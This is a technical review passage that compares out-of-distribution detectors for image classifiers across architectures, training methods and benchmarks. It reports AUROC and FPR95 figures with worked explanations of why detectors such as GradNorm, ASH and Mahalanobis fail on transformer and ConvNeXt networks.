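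Semantic closeness can't be the whole cause, because the far-OOD results collapse too.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, far-OOD AUROC | 90.3% | 41.8% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| ASH, far-OOD AUROC | 95.7% | 51.6% | 44.6% | 66.6% |
| DICE, far-OOD AUROC | 91.0% | 82.6% | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| Energy, far-OOD AUROC | 89.5% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 52.6% |

On Swin-T and ConvNeXt-B, GradNorm's AUROC is further below 50% on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data, as expected if the score responds to a real difference with the wrong sign. Printed circuits differ more from dogs than wolves do, so a score with the wrong sign misranks them more consistently. Flipping the sign would raise far-OOD AUROC to 84.4% on ConvNeXt-B but reduce it to 9.7% on the ResNet-50, and a developer who has only ID data can't tell which sign is correct for a given network.

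Whether a detector scores above or below chance can also depend on the test set. DICE on ConvNeXt-B had an AUROC of 11.5% on iNaturalist's plant images and 75.5% on Textures.

*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same AUROCs, to two decimals, for GradNorm and ASH on the two transformers. It used public weights from the same library and followed the same benchmark, so the agreement checks the procedure but adds no evidence from other networks. The paper suggests that these detectors depend on properties of convolutional features, but ConvNeXt-B contradicts this if "convolutional" refers to the architecture.

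Detection can also fall close to chance on older convolutional networks. ElAraby and colleagues list GradNorm's AUROC as 54.9% on the near-OOD sets and 57.6% on the far-OOD sets for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. *DAVIS* (2026) gives GradNorm an AUROC of 93.5% on CIFAR-10 with a network that also uses ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values to zero. The networks and test sets differ, and the results are more than 35 points apart, so quoting a single number for GradNorm would be misleading.

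Detectors that use feature distances can also fall to about chance. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, Shin and Kim measured an AUROC of 50.8% for the Mahalanobis detector on near-OOD data and 49.9% on far-OOD data. Scaling every feature vector to the same length raised the AUROCs to 70.9% and 92.0%, so the features of this network contained a usable signal that differences in vector length had obscured.

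### Energy rewards uncertainty

Part of the energy score's decline follows from its formula. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability and rearranging gives

$$S_{\text{energy}} = S_{\text{MaxLogit}} - \log S_{\text{MSP}}$$

The second term adds more to the energy score as the classifier becomes less confident. Suppose a husky has a top logit of 7.0 and an MSP of 0.95, while a wolf has a top logit of 6.5 and an MSP of 0.30. Both MaxLogit and MSP rank the husky higher. The husky's energy is 7.0 + 0.05 = 7.05 and the wolf's is 6.5 + 1.20 = 7.70, so energy ranks the wolf higher. The second term does little harm when ID images have much larger top logits than OOD images, but it does a lot of harm when the top logits are similar.

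Shin and Kim's near-OOD AUROCs fit this explanation.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 73.5% | 78.3% |
| MaxLogit | 76.5% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |

The identity is exact, but its role in these results is an inference because the tables don't give the distributions of the logits. It also could explain only the difference between MaxLogit and energy. MaxLogit itself performs worse than MSP on the ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, so the size of the top logit must be a poor indicator of novelty in those models even without the bonus.

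### Feature norms and GradNorm's reversal

GradNorm equals the feature norm multiplied by a measure of confidence, so at least one of these factors must rank many inputs the wrong way on the transformers. It is probably the norm. On the ImageNet ResNetv2-101 that Igoe and colleagues tested, multiplying by the feature norm improved every confidence measure but one, which fits the assumption that ID images have larger feature norms. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found in its tests that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, tended to have larger feature norms than ImageNet images. If the same is true of Shin and Kim's networks, GradNorm would tend to give OOD inputs higher scores than ID inputs.

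A second possible cause is LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each feature vector so its entries have mean zero and variance one, before learned adjustments. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) attributes a failure on a CIFAR-10 ViT-B/16 partly to LayerNorm, because it erases most of the variation in feature length. GradNorm, however, uses the sum of absolute values, which can vary even when the length is fixed. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but their absolute values sum to 2 and 4. If a husky activates a few features strongly and a circuit activates many weakly, the circuit has the larger sum and the higher GradNorm score.

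Both explanations remain conjectures for these results. MSP ranks ID images above OOD images on the same networks, which suggests that the confidence factor is not the cause. However, GradNorm measures confidence by the distance from a uniform prediction, which can rank images differently from MSP. Measuring the two factors separately on each network would settle the question, but Shin and Kim report only their product.

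### Signed features and ASH

ASH relies on the fact that ReLU networks never produce negative features. Its binary version replaces each of the largest features with the sum of all the original features divided by the number kept, and sets the rest to zero. With features (4, 3, 1, 0) and two features kept, the sum is 8 and the result is (4, 4, 0, 0). With signed features (2, 1, −1, −2), the sum is zero, so the result is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the logits no longer depend on the image. If the sum is negative, the largest features become negative and lower the logit of the class they would normally support. LayerNorm makes zero or negative sums likely because its features add up to zero before the learned adjustments.

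*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ASH and a related detector, SCALE, fail on ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 even when their pruning settings are tuned on held-out OOD data. It attributes the failure to negative feature values. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues instead emphasize that ASH assumes most features are close to zero, whereas LayerNorm leaves transformer features spread out. Pruning therefore removes much of the signal, whatever its sign.

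*DAVIS* provides the best counter-evidence. It compared CIFAR networks that use ReLU with ones that use SiLU, GELU or Tanh, activation functions that allow negative outputs. Tanh is the strongest test because its outputs range from −1 to 1, while those of SiLU and GELU never fall far below zero. The table compares AUROCs for ReLU and Tanh.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ReLU | CIFAR-10, Tanh | CIFAR-100, ReLU | CIFAR-100, Tanh |
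|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH (scaling version) | 96.0% | 95.7% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| DICE | 94.7% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| GradNorm | 93.5% | 94.0% | 76.9% | 70.2% |

The scores are somewhat lower on CIFAR-100, but none collapses, so a signed activation function is not enough to cause the failure. These networks don't have the ViT's architecture, and the scaling version of ASH differs from the binary one, so LayerNorm could still be the deciding factor.

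The reshaping detectors also differed from one another in Shin and Kim's results. ReAct, which only caps large values, needs no assumption about the sum of the features. It reached a near-OOD AUROC of 69.3% on the ViT-B/16 and 77.6% on ConvNeXt-B, both well above energy without the cap. DICE, which removes weights instead of features, did better than energy on the ViT-B/16 but collapsed on Swin-T and ConvNeXt-B, so signed features alone can't explain its failures either.

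*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 and four ViT-B/16 models, suggests more broadly that researchers may have implicitly tuned many detectors to ResNet activations. That would explain why so many collapses appear on newer networks, but not which property of the activations each detector needs.

### Saturated softmax values

Rounding can also remove a detector's signal. In 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax probability closer to 1 than about 0.00000003 becomes exactly 1. Suppose 96 of 100 dogs and all 100 wolves have an MSP of exactly 1. The highest threshold that accepts at least 95 dogs is 1, so every wolf is accepted too and the detection rate is zero. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 48%.

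Ties of this kind are a poor explanation for the transformer results, because they push AUROC towards 50% and can't produce values such as 15.6%. Energy doesn't use softmax probabilities, yet it did worse than MSP on all three of the newer networks in the tables. Saturation could still contribute indirectly to GradNorm's failure by making the ranking depend on the feature norm.

### Training outliers into the null space

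Training can also push a detector below chance. PFS, a training method published in 2025, uses auxiliary outlier images and pushes their features into the classifier's null space, the directions that don't affect the logits. This improves logit scores, because outliers then produce little response in any class. Abrahao reimplemented PFS and used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On the near-OOD sets, PFS raised MSP's AUROC from 88.0% with ordinary training to 93.8%, but lowered KNN's from 90.6% to 14.4%. On CIFAR-100, KNN's AUROC with PFS was 19.8%.

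Abrahao explains the failure with a theorem. If ID features lie entirely outside the null space and OOD features entirely inside it, the two are perpendicular, and the distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{r_{\text{ID}}^2 + r_{\text{OOD}}^2}$$

where the two r's are their lengths. The distance is the same whichever class the ID feature belongs to, so KNN loses the variation between classes. But a constant distance doesn't imply a reversed ranking. If every wolf were 5.7 units from the nearest husky and huskies were 1 unit from one another, KNN would detect every wolf.

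The measured features make the reversal harder to explain. ID features had an average length of 4.51, with 60.7% of their squared length outside the null space, so they don't meet the theorem's condition. For OOD features, the figures were 3.55 and 7.3%. The typical ID feature therefore had a length of about 3.5 outside the null space, and the typical OOD feature about 1.0, which puts them at least 2.5 units apart. KNN would reverse only if many ID test images were even further than that from their neighbours in the training set. The measurements offered in support of the theorem don't include that distance, so the cause of the measured collapse is only partly established.

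LogitNorm, another training method, caused energy, a logit-based detector, to fail. LogitNorm rescales the logits before computing the training loss, so training doesn't directly encourage their overall size to be larger on ID images, and energy depends on that size. Abrahao reports an energy AUROC of 29.7% for LogitNorm on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Energy didn't fail with LogitNorm on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, where its AUROC was 91.0%.

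### Published cases of exactly zero detection

Bitterwolf and colleagues report several cases in which a detector caught none of the out-of-distribution images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images. Besides NINCO, they tested detectors on simple synthetic images like those a faulty or covered camera might produce, with 400 images in each test. The table converts their results to detection rates.

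| Classifier | Detector | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | MSP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | ViM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Cosine similarity to class directions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT, first trained on ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |
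| ViT, first trained on ImageNet-21K | ViM | 100% | 0% | 54% |

These zeros are exact, since one flagged image out of 400 would have raised the rate to 0.25%. They are less surprising than 400 independent misses would be, because the black images differ only in size and file format and a classifier should respond to them almost identically. The logit score passes these tests and the feature distances fail them, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the null-space argument alone.

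Feature length may explain the failures, because cosine similarity ignores it and catches every image. *Mahalanobis++* tested the effect of length by shrinking the features of OOD images. At about half their original length, the Mahalanobis detector accepted all of them. For example, suppose that after rescaling by the covariance, a class mean has a squared length of 20, ID features typically lie at a squared distance of 100 from it, and the detector rejects anything beyond 124. It rejects an OOD feature that lies at a squared distance of 200 from the mean, displaced in a direction perpendicular to the mean vector. Halving the feature vector reduces the squared distance to 200/4 + 20/4 = 55, so the detector accepts the input and scores it as more typical than nearly all real ID images.

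In the results cited here, detection rates for near-OOD photographs come close to zero but don't reach it. The averages in Shin and Kim's tables are near the level of a random score, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 5%. For DICE on ConvNeXt-B, they report an FPR95 of 100.00% on iNaturalist, a far-OOD set. If they counted accepted OOD images, DICE flagged none of the 10,000 plant images. They probably used a different convention, under which the AUROC of 11.5% limits the detection rate to at most 12%.

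Detection of a single class can fall below chance even when the overall result is good. The best combination in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, Mahalanobis with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, detected only 2% of NINCO's images of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often mistake for ImageNet's "sea lion". A ViT classifier for ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the same images correctly, so a network of the same kind can distinguish the two animals. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes may have removed the difference from the features, or the Mahalanobis distance may give it too little weight.

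## Failure rates by detector family

Comparing detector families is only fair if every detector uses the same trained classifier. Even then, which family fails most depends on whether failure means poor performance on near-OOD inputs or a large drop in performance from far-OOD to near-OOD inputs. A detector with a large drop can still be the best available on near-OOD inputs.

### Eighteen detectors on one ResNet-50

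Shin and Kim ran 18 detectors on one public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The table covers nine of them. The loss is the far-OOD AUROC minus the near-OOD AUROC, in percentage points.

| Family | Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Loss | Near-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 9.2 | 65.7% |
| Logits | Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 13.6 | 68.6% |
| Logits | GEN | 76.9% | 89.8% | 12.9 | 65.3% |
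| Reshaped activations | ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 17.6 | 63.3% |
| Gradients | GradNorm | 73.0% | 90.3% | 17.3 | 78.9% |
| Feature distances | KNN | 68.6% | 90.3% | 21.7 | 74.2% |
| Feature distances | Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.1% | 18.7 | 85.4% |
| Feature distances | Relative Mahalanobis | 76.7% | 86.2% | 9.5 | 65.3% |
| Combination | ViM | 72.0% | 92.6% | 20.6 | 71.3% |

Mahalanobis scored lowest on near-OOD data, not far above chance, and KNN lost the most points. The logit-based detectors lost 9 to 14 points and scored within about two points of ASH, the best detector on near-OOD data. On this network, feature-distance detectors were the family that lost the most, and logit-based detectors were not the weakest family by either measure.

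Failure rates depend less on detector family than these extremes suggest. The background correction in relative Mahalanobis raised near-OOD AUROC by 21 points over plain Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring the distance, reached 74.7%. Applying both corrections gave 75.8%, so their benefits were not additive. The spread within the distance family is larger than the difference between the logit scores and most other detectors.

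Gradient-based detectors did somewhat worse than logit-based ones on near-OOD data. GradNorm was three points below MSP there, although it was five points ahead on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues measured ODIN on the same kind of ResNet-50 and found an AUROC of 74.8% on near-OOD data, 14.7 points below its 89.5% on far-OOD data.

Zhang and colleagues report slightly different figures for KNN than Shin and Kim do, at 71.1% on near-OOD data and 90.2% on far-OOD data. The difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues tune each detector's settings on held-out OOD images. On these figures, KNN drops 19.1 points from far-OOD to near-OOD data, and ViM drops the most, at 20.6 points.

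### What the loss measures

A small drop from far-OOD to near-OOD data can mean that a detector was already poor on far-OOD data. MSP dropped only 9.2 points because it scored 85.2% on far-OOD data, one of the lowest results. ASH dropped almost twice as much and still scored higher than MSP on near-OOD data.

The order also changes if the loss is measured as a ratio of ranking errors. The ranking error, 100% minus AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. ASH's ranking error rose from 4.3% on far-OOD data to 21.8% on near-OOD data, a factor of five. KNN's rose from 9.7% to 31.4%, a factor of three, so ASH lost more than KNN in relative terms. MSP's rose by a factor of 1.6. Both versions of the loss measure how much a far-OOD result overstates near-OOD performance, which is useful when a paper reports only far-OOD tests, but neither shows which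 detector is better.

Part of the distance family's loss comes from one far-OOD set, Textures. KNN had an AUROC of 97.5% on Textures but only 86.7% on each of the other two far sets. Without Textures, KNN's loss falls to 18.1 points, still the largest of the nine. Mahalanobis's loss falls much further, from 18.7 to 10.8 points, about the same as MSP's 10.6. The claim that distance-based detectors lose the most is therefore well supported for KNN and ViM, but for Mahalanobis it depends mostly on how well it detects Textures inputs.

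GradNorm's FPR95 is 78.9%, worse than KNN's 74.2%, even though GradNorm's AUROC is 4.4 points higher. Shin and Kim probably count OOD images as the positives, in which case GradNorm would flag 78.9% of ordinary ImageNet images at a threshold that catches 95% of near-OOD images. On NINCO alone, GradNorm had the highest FPR95 of all 18 detectors, at 79.5%. If OOD images are the positives, the OOD images with the highest scores determine the threshold, so GradNorm must give some NINCO images scores that are high even for ID images.

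### SSB-hard and NINCO separately

The near-OOD averages combine two test sets on which the families behave differently. These are AUROCs for the same ResNet-50.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| Energy | 72.1% | 79.7% |
| GEN | 72.0% | 81.7% |
| ASH | 72.9% | 83.5% |
| GradNorm | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| KNN | 59.5% | 77.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.5% | 62.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 66.4% | 83.0% |
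| Relative Mahalanobis | 71.5% | 82.0% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 78.6% |

The better distance scores are competitive on NINCO, where Mahalanobis++ came second of the 18 detectors. Distance scores do poorly mainly on SSB-hard, where KNN was 12.6 points below MSP and plain Mahalanobis ranked OOD images slightly above ID ones. GradNorm, by contrast, matched the logit scores on SSB-hard but trailed MSP by six points on NINCO.

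The same split appears on a different network, a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. *RankOOD* reports nearly equal AUROCs for KNN (86.1%) and MSP (86.3%) on NINCO, but a lower AUROC for KNN (77.0%) than for MSP (80.4%) on SSB-hard.

One possible reason is that irrelevant feature directions mask the relevant ones. This effect should be strong on SSB-hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's. Relative Mahalanobis, which discounts irrelevant directions, did much better on SSB-hard than plain Mahalanobis. That result is consistent with this explanation, but the tables don't test it directly.

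The average also gives the two sets equal weight, although SSB-hard has eight times as many images. Pooling them would weight each set's AUROC by its number of images, because AUROC is an average over OOD images. KNN's near-OOD AUROC would then be 61.4% and MSP's 72.9%, widening the gap between them from 7.5 to 11.5 points. Neither weighting is more correct, because the right mix depends on the inputs a deployed system will receive.

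### Slower progress on near-OOD data

Zhang and colleagues found that, among the methods they tested on ImageNet-1K, those better at far-OOD detection tended to be better at near-OOD detection too, but by a smaller margin. For example, in Shin and Kim's results, ASH's ranking error was 71% lower on far-OOD data than that of MSP, a method published about six years earlier, but only 9% lower on near-OOD data.

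Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes: near-OOD detection is harder, and researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets. The way Zhang and colleagues grouped ImageNet's test sets by difficulty also contributes.

The recent method *DAVIS* also improves detection more on far-OOD inputs than on near-OOD ones. The last step of a convolutional backbone usually averages each feature over all positions in the image. *DAVIS* also uses the maximum or the spread of those values, which the average discards. With a ResNet-50, this lowered FPR95 by 8.0% relative to the best earlier method on far-OOD sets, but by only 2.6% on near-OOD sets.

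No detector in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark ranked first on every dataset. The highest near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 82.2%, from ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes altered versions of each training image. Without AugMix, ASH reached 78.2%. AugMix raised MSP's AUROC by only 1.5 points.

The "full-spectrum" test adds corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID data, all of which a good detector should accept. With these images included, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods dropped by more than ten points. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, below GradNorm, which fell from 73.0% to 62.7%.

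GradNorm may have lost less because its score hardly drops when the classifier splits its probability between a few known classes. Logit and gradient scores may therefore rank differently on images from a camera that often takes poor pictures than they do on a clean test set.

### Failure rates on CIFAR-10

The detector families rank very differently on CIFAR-10. *RankOOD* lists these averages over three ResNet-18 training runs, with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the near-OOD sets.

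| Family | Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distances | KNN | 90.6% | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| Feature distances | Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Combination | ViM | 88.7% | 44.8% | 25.1% |
| Logits | MSP | 88.0% | 48.2% | 31.7% |
| Feature distances | Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Logits | GEN | 88.2% | 53.7% | 34.7% |
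| Logits | Energy | 87.6% | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| Reshaped activations | DICE | 78.3% | 70.0% | 51.8% |
| Gradients | ODIN | 82.9% | 76.2% | 57.6% |
| Reshaped activations | ASH | 75.3% | 86.8% | 79.0% |
| Feature distances | MDSEns | 60.4% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Gradients | GradNorm | 54.9% | 94.7% | 91.9% |

Like *RankOOD*'s ImageNet figures, these FPR95 values probably follow the reversed convention, since the AUROCs beside them match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimals. If so, a KNN detector that catches 95% of the near-OOD images also flags 34% of the CIFAR-10 images. GradNorm flags 94.7% of them, and a random score would flag 95%.

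KNN was the best of these detectors on CIFAR-10 but the second worst in the ImageNet table, where ASH was best. ASH was third worst on CIFAR-10. The gradient scores were poor in both experiments. CIFAR-10 results would probably have been a poor guide to choosing a detector for ImageNet.

Detectors with similar AUROC can have very different FPR95. Energy's AUROC was half a point below MSP's, but its FPR95 was 13 points higher. Some near-OOD images must therefore rank very high among the ID images under energy. Across training runs, the standard deviation of FPR95 was 4.6 points for energy, 6.1 for ODIN and 0.4 for KNN, so a small lead in a single run may be due to chance.

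MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, is the clearest case of a detector that works on far-OOD data but fails on near-OOD data. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 98.2% on MNIST's handwritten digits and 43.9% on CIFAR-10. Early layers respond to colours and edges, which differ greatly between digits and photographs but hardly at all between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same parent collection.

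The CIFAR-100 results also suggest that the distance scores' success depends on the training classes. The network design and image size are the same as for CIFAR-10, but there are 100 classes and the classifier's accuracy is 77% instead of 95%. KNN's near-OOD AUROC fell to 80.2%, level with MSP's 80.3%, and plain Mahalanobis fell from 84.2% to 58.7%. GradNorm improved from 54.9% to 70.1% but stayed well behind MSP. The near-OOD sets also differ, because each dataset serves as a near-OOD set for the other, so the number of classes is only one possible cause.

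The average again obscures a difference between datasets. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, KNN's FPR95 was 49.7% on TinyImageNet and 72.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.7% and 58.9% for MSP. KNN did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, whose images come from the same parent collection as the training images.

Outlier Exposure, which trains a model with extra images as examples of what to reject, has an average near-OOD FPR95 of 30.7% for CIFAR-100, by far the lowest in the comparison. That average combines 0.2% on TinyImageNet with 61.3% on CIFAR-10, where the method did slightly worse than plain MSP. Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resemble TinyImageNet.

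### Unseen classes inside ImageNet's own validation set

The usual near-OOD images come from outside ImageNet's collection, so they may differ from ID images in ways unrelated to class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) instead took its near-OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set. An earlier project, ReImageNet, re-annotated all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. It marked 474 of these "no ImageNet-1k class" and the rest "uncertain".

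Two trained annotators independently examined each of these images. They had a description written by a multimodal language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of ImageNet classes that the image might belong to. One list came from a model that compares images with class names, and the other from labels that earlier annotators had often confused. An image counted as OOD only if it showed a nameable object from outside the 1,000 classes and nothing from those classes. When the two annotators disagreed, a third joined, and all three had to agree.

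| Verdict | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside ImageNet's classes | 655 | 25.2% |
| Contains an ImageNet object | 962 | 37.0% |
| Ambiguous, left out of the experiments | 980 | 37.7% |

One of the 655 images shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray". The images cover 522 classes, and 358 images show a close relative of the original label, such as another breed or a species of the same genus. The check was necessary because 197 of the 474 images marked "no ImageNet-1k class" contained an ImageNet object.

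Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested 21 detectors on eight networks that had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K labels, or fitted with a linear classifier for those labels. They define FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted, so subtracting their FPR95 from 100% gives the detection rate. The best of the 168 combinations accepted 64.4% of the OOD images, a detection rate of 35.6%. Only vision-language models given the names of classes outside the ID set did better.

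A stronger network helped much less on the new set than on NINCO. With ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 59.4% of NINCO's images and 80.2% of the new set's. With EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters, the best detector accepted 16.9% and 65.0%, respectively. These rates are optimistic because they come from whichever detector did best on the test images, and a developer would have to choose one beforehand.

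The next table compares families. Relative Mahalanobis++ is the relative Mahalanobis score with feature vectors scaled to the same length.

| Family | Detector | FPR95, ResNet-50 | FPR95, EVA02-L | Mean FPR95, eight networks | Mean AUROC, eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | MSP | 85.8% | 70.5% | 78.4% | 74.0% |
| Logits | Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Logits | GEN | 86.3% | 67.0% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
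| Reshaped activations | ReAct | 96.9% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 71.6% |
| Reshaped activations | ASH | 86.4% | 87.2% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Reshaped activations | DICE | 88.4% | 84.7% | 90.4% | 55.5% |
| Feature distances | KNN | 91.5% | 75.3% | 82.0% | 69.7% |
| Feature distances | Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| Feature distances | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 65.0% | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| Combination | ViM | 87.0% | 68.2% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

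Reshaping detectors were the weakest group, accepting 83.6% of the images on average over the eight networks. ASH and DICE account for most of that high average and for several of the collapses on transformers. ReAct did about as well on average as the five logit scores, which averaged 76.1%. The ten feature-based scores averaged 75.8%. GradNorm and ODIN were not among the 21 detectors tested.

Many differences between individual detectors are small enough that they could be due to sampling error. With only 655 images, this error can move a failure rate by up to 3.9 points in either direction. On EVA02-L, 13 of the 21 detectors, including at least one from every group, have failure rates between 65.0% and 68.2%.

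AUROC separates the same detectors much more clearly. On EVA02-L, energy accepted 67.2% of the OOD images and relative Mahalanobis++ accepted 65.0%, but their AUROCs were 68.9% and 84.2%. The difference lies in how each detector ranks the OOD images it accepts. Every flagged image scores below at least 95% of ID images, so these figures put bounds on how the accepted ones rank. A random ID image outscores a random accepted OOD image 54% to 56% of the time under energy and 76% to 78% of the time under relative Mahalanobis++. Energy therefore hardly distinguishes the OOD images it misses from ID images, while relative Mahalanobis++ still usually ranks its misses lower. A developer who could tolerate rejecting more than 5% of ID images would probably gain much more from relative Mahalanobis++.

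The 65% failure rate comes from images that got into ImageNet because people mistook them for one of its classes. The set therefore selects for confusing cases, and its failure rate can't be taken as typical of unseen classes. ImageNet's training images were labelled in a similar way, so some of them probably contain the same mistakes. A classifier trained on barbs labelled "electric ray" would likely accept another barb, because it was trained on similar images even though barbs are not one of its classes.

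The ResNet-50 column also can't be compared directly with Shin and Kim's results, because the two ResNet-50s were almost certainly trained differently. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 98.3% on Textures in Shin and Kim's tests, but none of the 21 detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested with a ResNet-50, including Mahalanobis++, exceeded 91.2% on that set. ReAct had a near-OOD AUROC of 77.4% on Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 but detected only 3.1% of the new images on Rozumnyi and colleagues' network, fewer than a random score would.

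## How architecture and training change which detectors fail

ReAct performs very differently on two ResNet-50s, and other detectors' performance also depends on the classifier. Changing the classifier's architecture or training can reorder the entire ranking of detectors. Shin and Kim's near-OOD AUROCs show how much the ranking can differ between two public ImageNet classifiers.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Change |
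|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 73.5% | −2.5 |
| Energy | 75.9% | 62.4% | −13.5 |
| Mahalanobis (MDS) | 55.4% | 79.0% | +23.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (RMDS) | 76.7% | 80.0% | +3.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.7% | 79.9% | +5.2 |

Plain Mahalanobis ranked last of 18 detectors on the ResNet-50 but fourth on the ViT-B/16, behind three of its own variants. Energy fell from tenth on the ResNet-50 to fifteenth on the ViT-B/16, and ASH fell from first to seventeenth.

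The rank correlation between two networks is 1 if the detectors rank in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite. Over all 18 near-OOD AUROCs, it is −0.27 between the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16, so a detector's rank on the ResNet-50 is no guide to its rank on the ViT-B/16. It is 0.79 between the ViT-B/16 and the Swin-T, which are both transformers.

Feature length accounts for much of the largest change. *Mahalanobis++* attributes the erratic results of Mahalanobis scores to strong variations in feature norms, and reports that rescaling the features improved these scores across 44 models. In the table, this rescaling shrinks the gap between the two networks from 23.6 points to 5.2. The ViT-B/16 gains less than a point from it.

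The comparison doesn't isolate architecture, because the two networks also differ in their number of features and public checkpoints usually differ in training recipe. The ViT's advantage also varies by dataset. The best detector on NINCO reached 87.2% with the ViT-B/16 and 83.5% with the ResNet-50. On SSB-hard, a different detector was best for each network, but their best results were almost identical, at 73.1% and 73.0%.

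### Fifty-six ResNet-50s that differ only in training

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 models with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training images (ImageNet-1K) but different training methods. The methods were image augmentation, contrastive learning, longer and more elaborate schedules, and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The study ran 21 detectors on each model over eight OOD sets: the usual two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets, two sets of simple greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and a synthetic set. It retuned the detectors' settings for every model, so defaults chosen for the standard ResNet-50 don't explain the differences.

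More accurate classifiers tended to detect OOD inputs better only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), although many researchers assume the relationship holds in general. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate models came from adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it. The model trained with the largest allowed change to each pixel had an accuracy of 54.6% and an average AUROC of 70.6%. A model from the same family trained on unaltered images had 75.9% and 88.9%.

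The paper calls this a rise followed by a fall, but with a correlation of −0.08, accuracy above the baseline predicts almost nothing about detection performance. A model trained with AutoAugment, which searches for useful image distortions, had an above-baseline accuracy of 77.5% and still averaged an AUROC of 89.5%. The fall is pronounced for ReAct and SCALE but negligible for GEN. Near-OOD sets showed the same rise and fall as the other sets, with a smaller spread between the best and worst results.

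Part of the rise is arithmetic. MSP separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified ones with only 67.7%. Because AUROC is an average over ID images, a classifier with accuracy a has

$$\text{AUROC} = a \times 90.7\% + (1-a)\times 67.7\%$$

If both figures stay fixed, ten more points of accuracy add 2.3 points of AUROC even though the classifier treats unseen classes no better. For KNN, the two figures were 89.1% and 84.0%, so the same gain adds only 0.5 points. This difference fits the steeper rise the study found for confidence scores.

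MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of training images, and a newer training recipe from the torchvision library compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits. This hurts ReAct and SCALE, which depend on the activation patterns that these methods alter. ASH, DICE and GradNorm also got their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop detectors.

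In an analysis of variance, the kind of OOD data accounted for 34.2% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between model and detector accounted for 21.1%, far more than either did alone. When the study left out the near-OOD sets, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%. Detector performance was more uniformly poor on near-OOD data, so choosing the right detector for a given ResNet-50 probably helps less there than the 21.1% suggests.

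SCALE had the best average rank overall (5.2 out of 21), followed by GRAM (6.5), which compares activation statistics from many layers with those of the training data. This ranking also needs careful interpretation because it includes results on digits, clothing and synthetic images, on which a detector can do well without being able to tell a wolf from a husky.

### Neural collapse and the choice of detector

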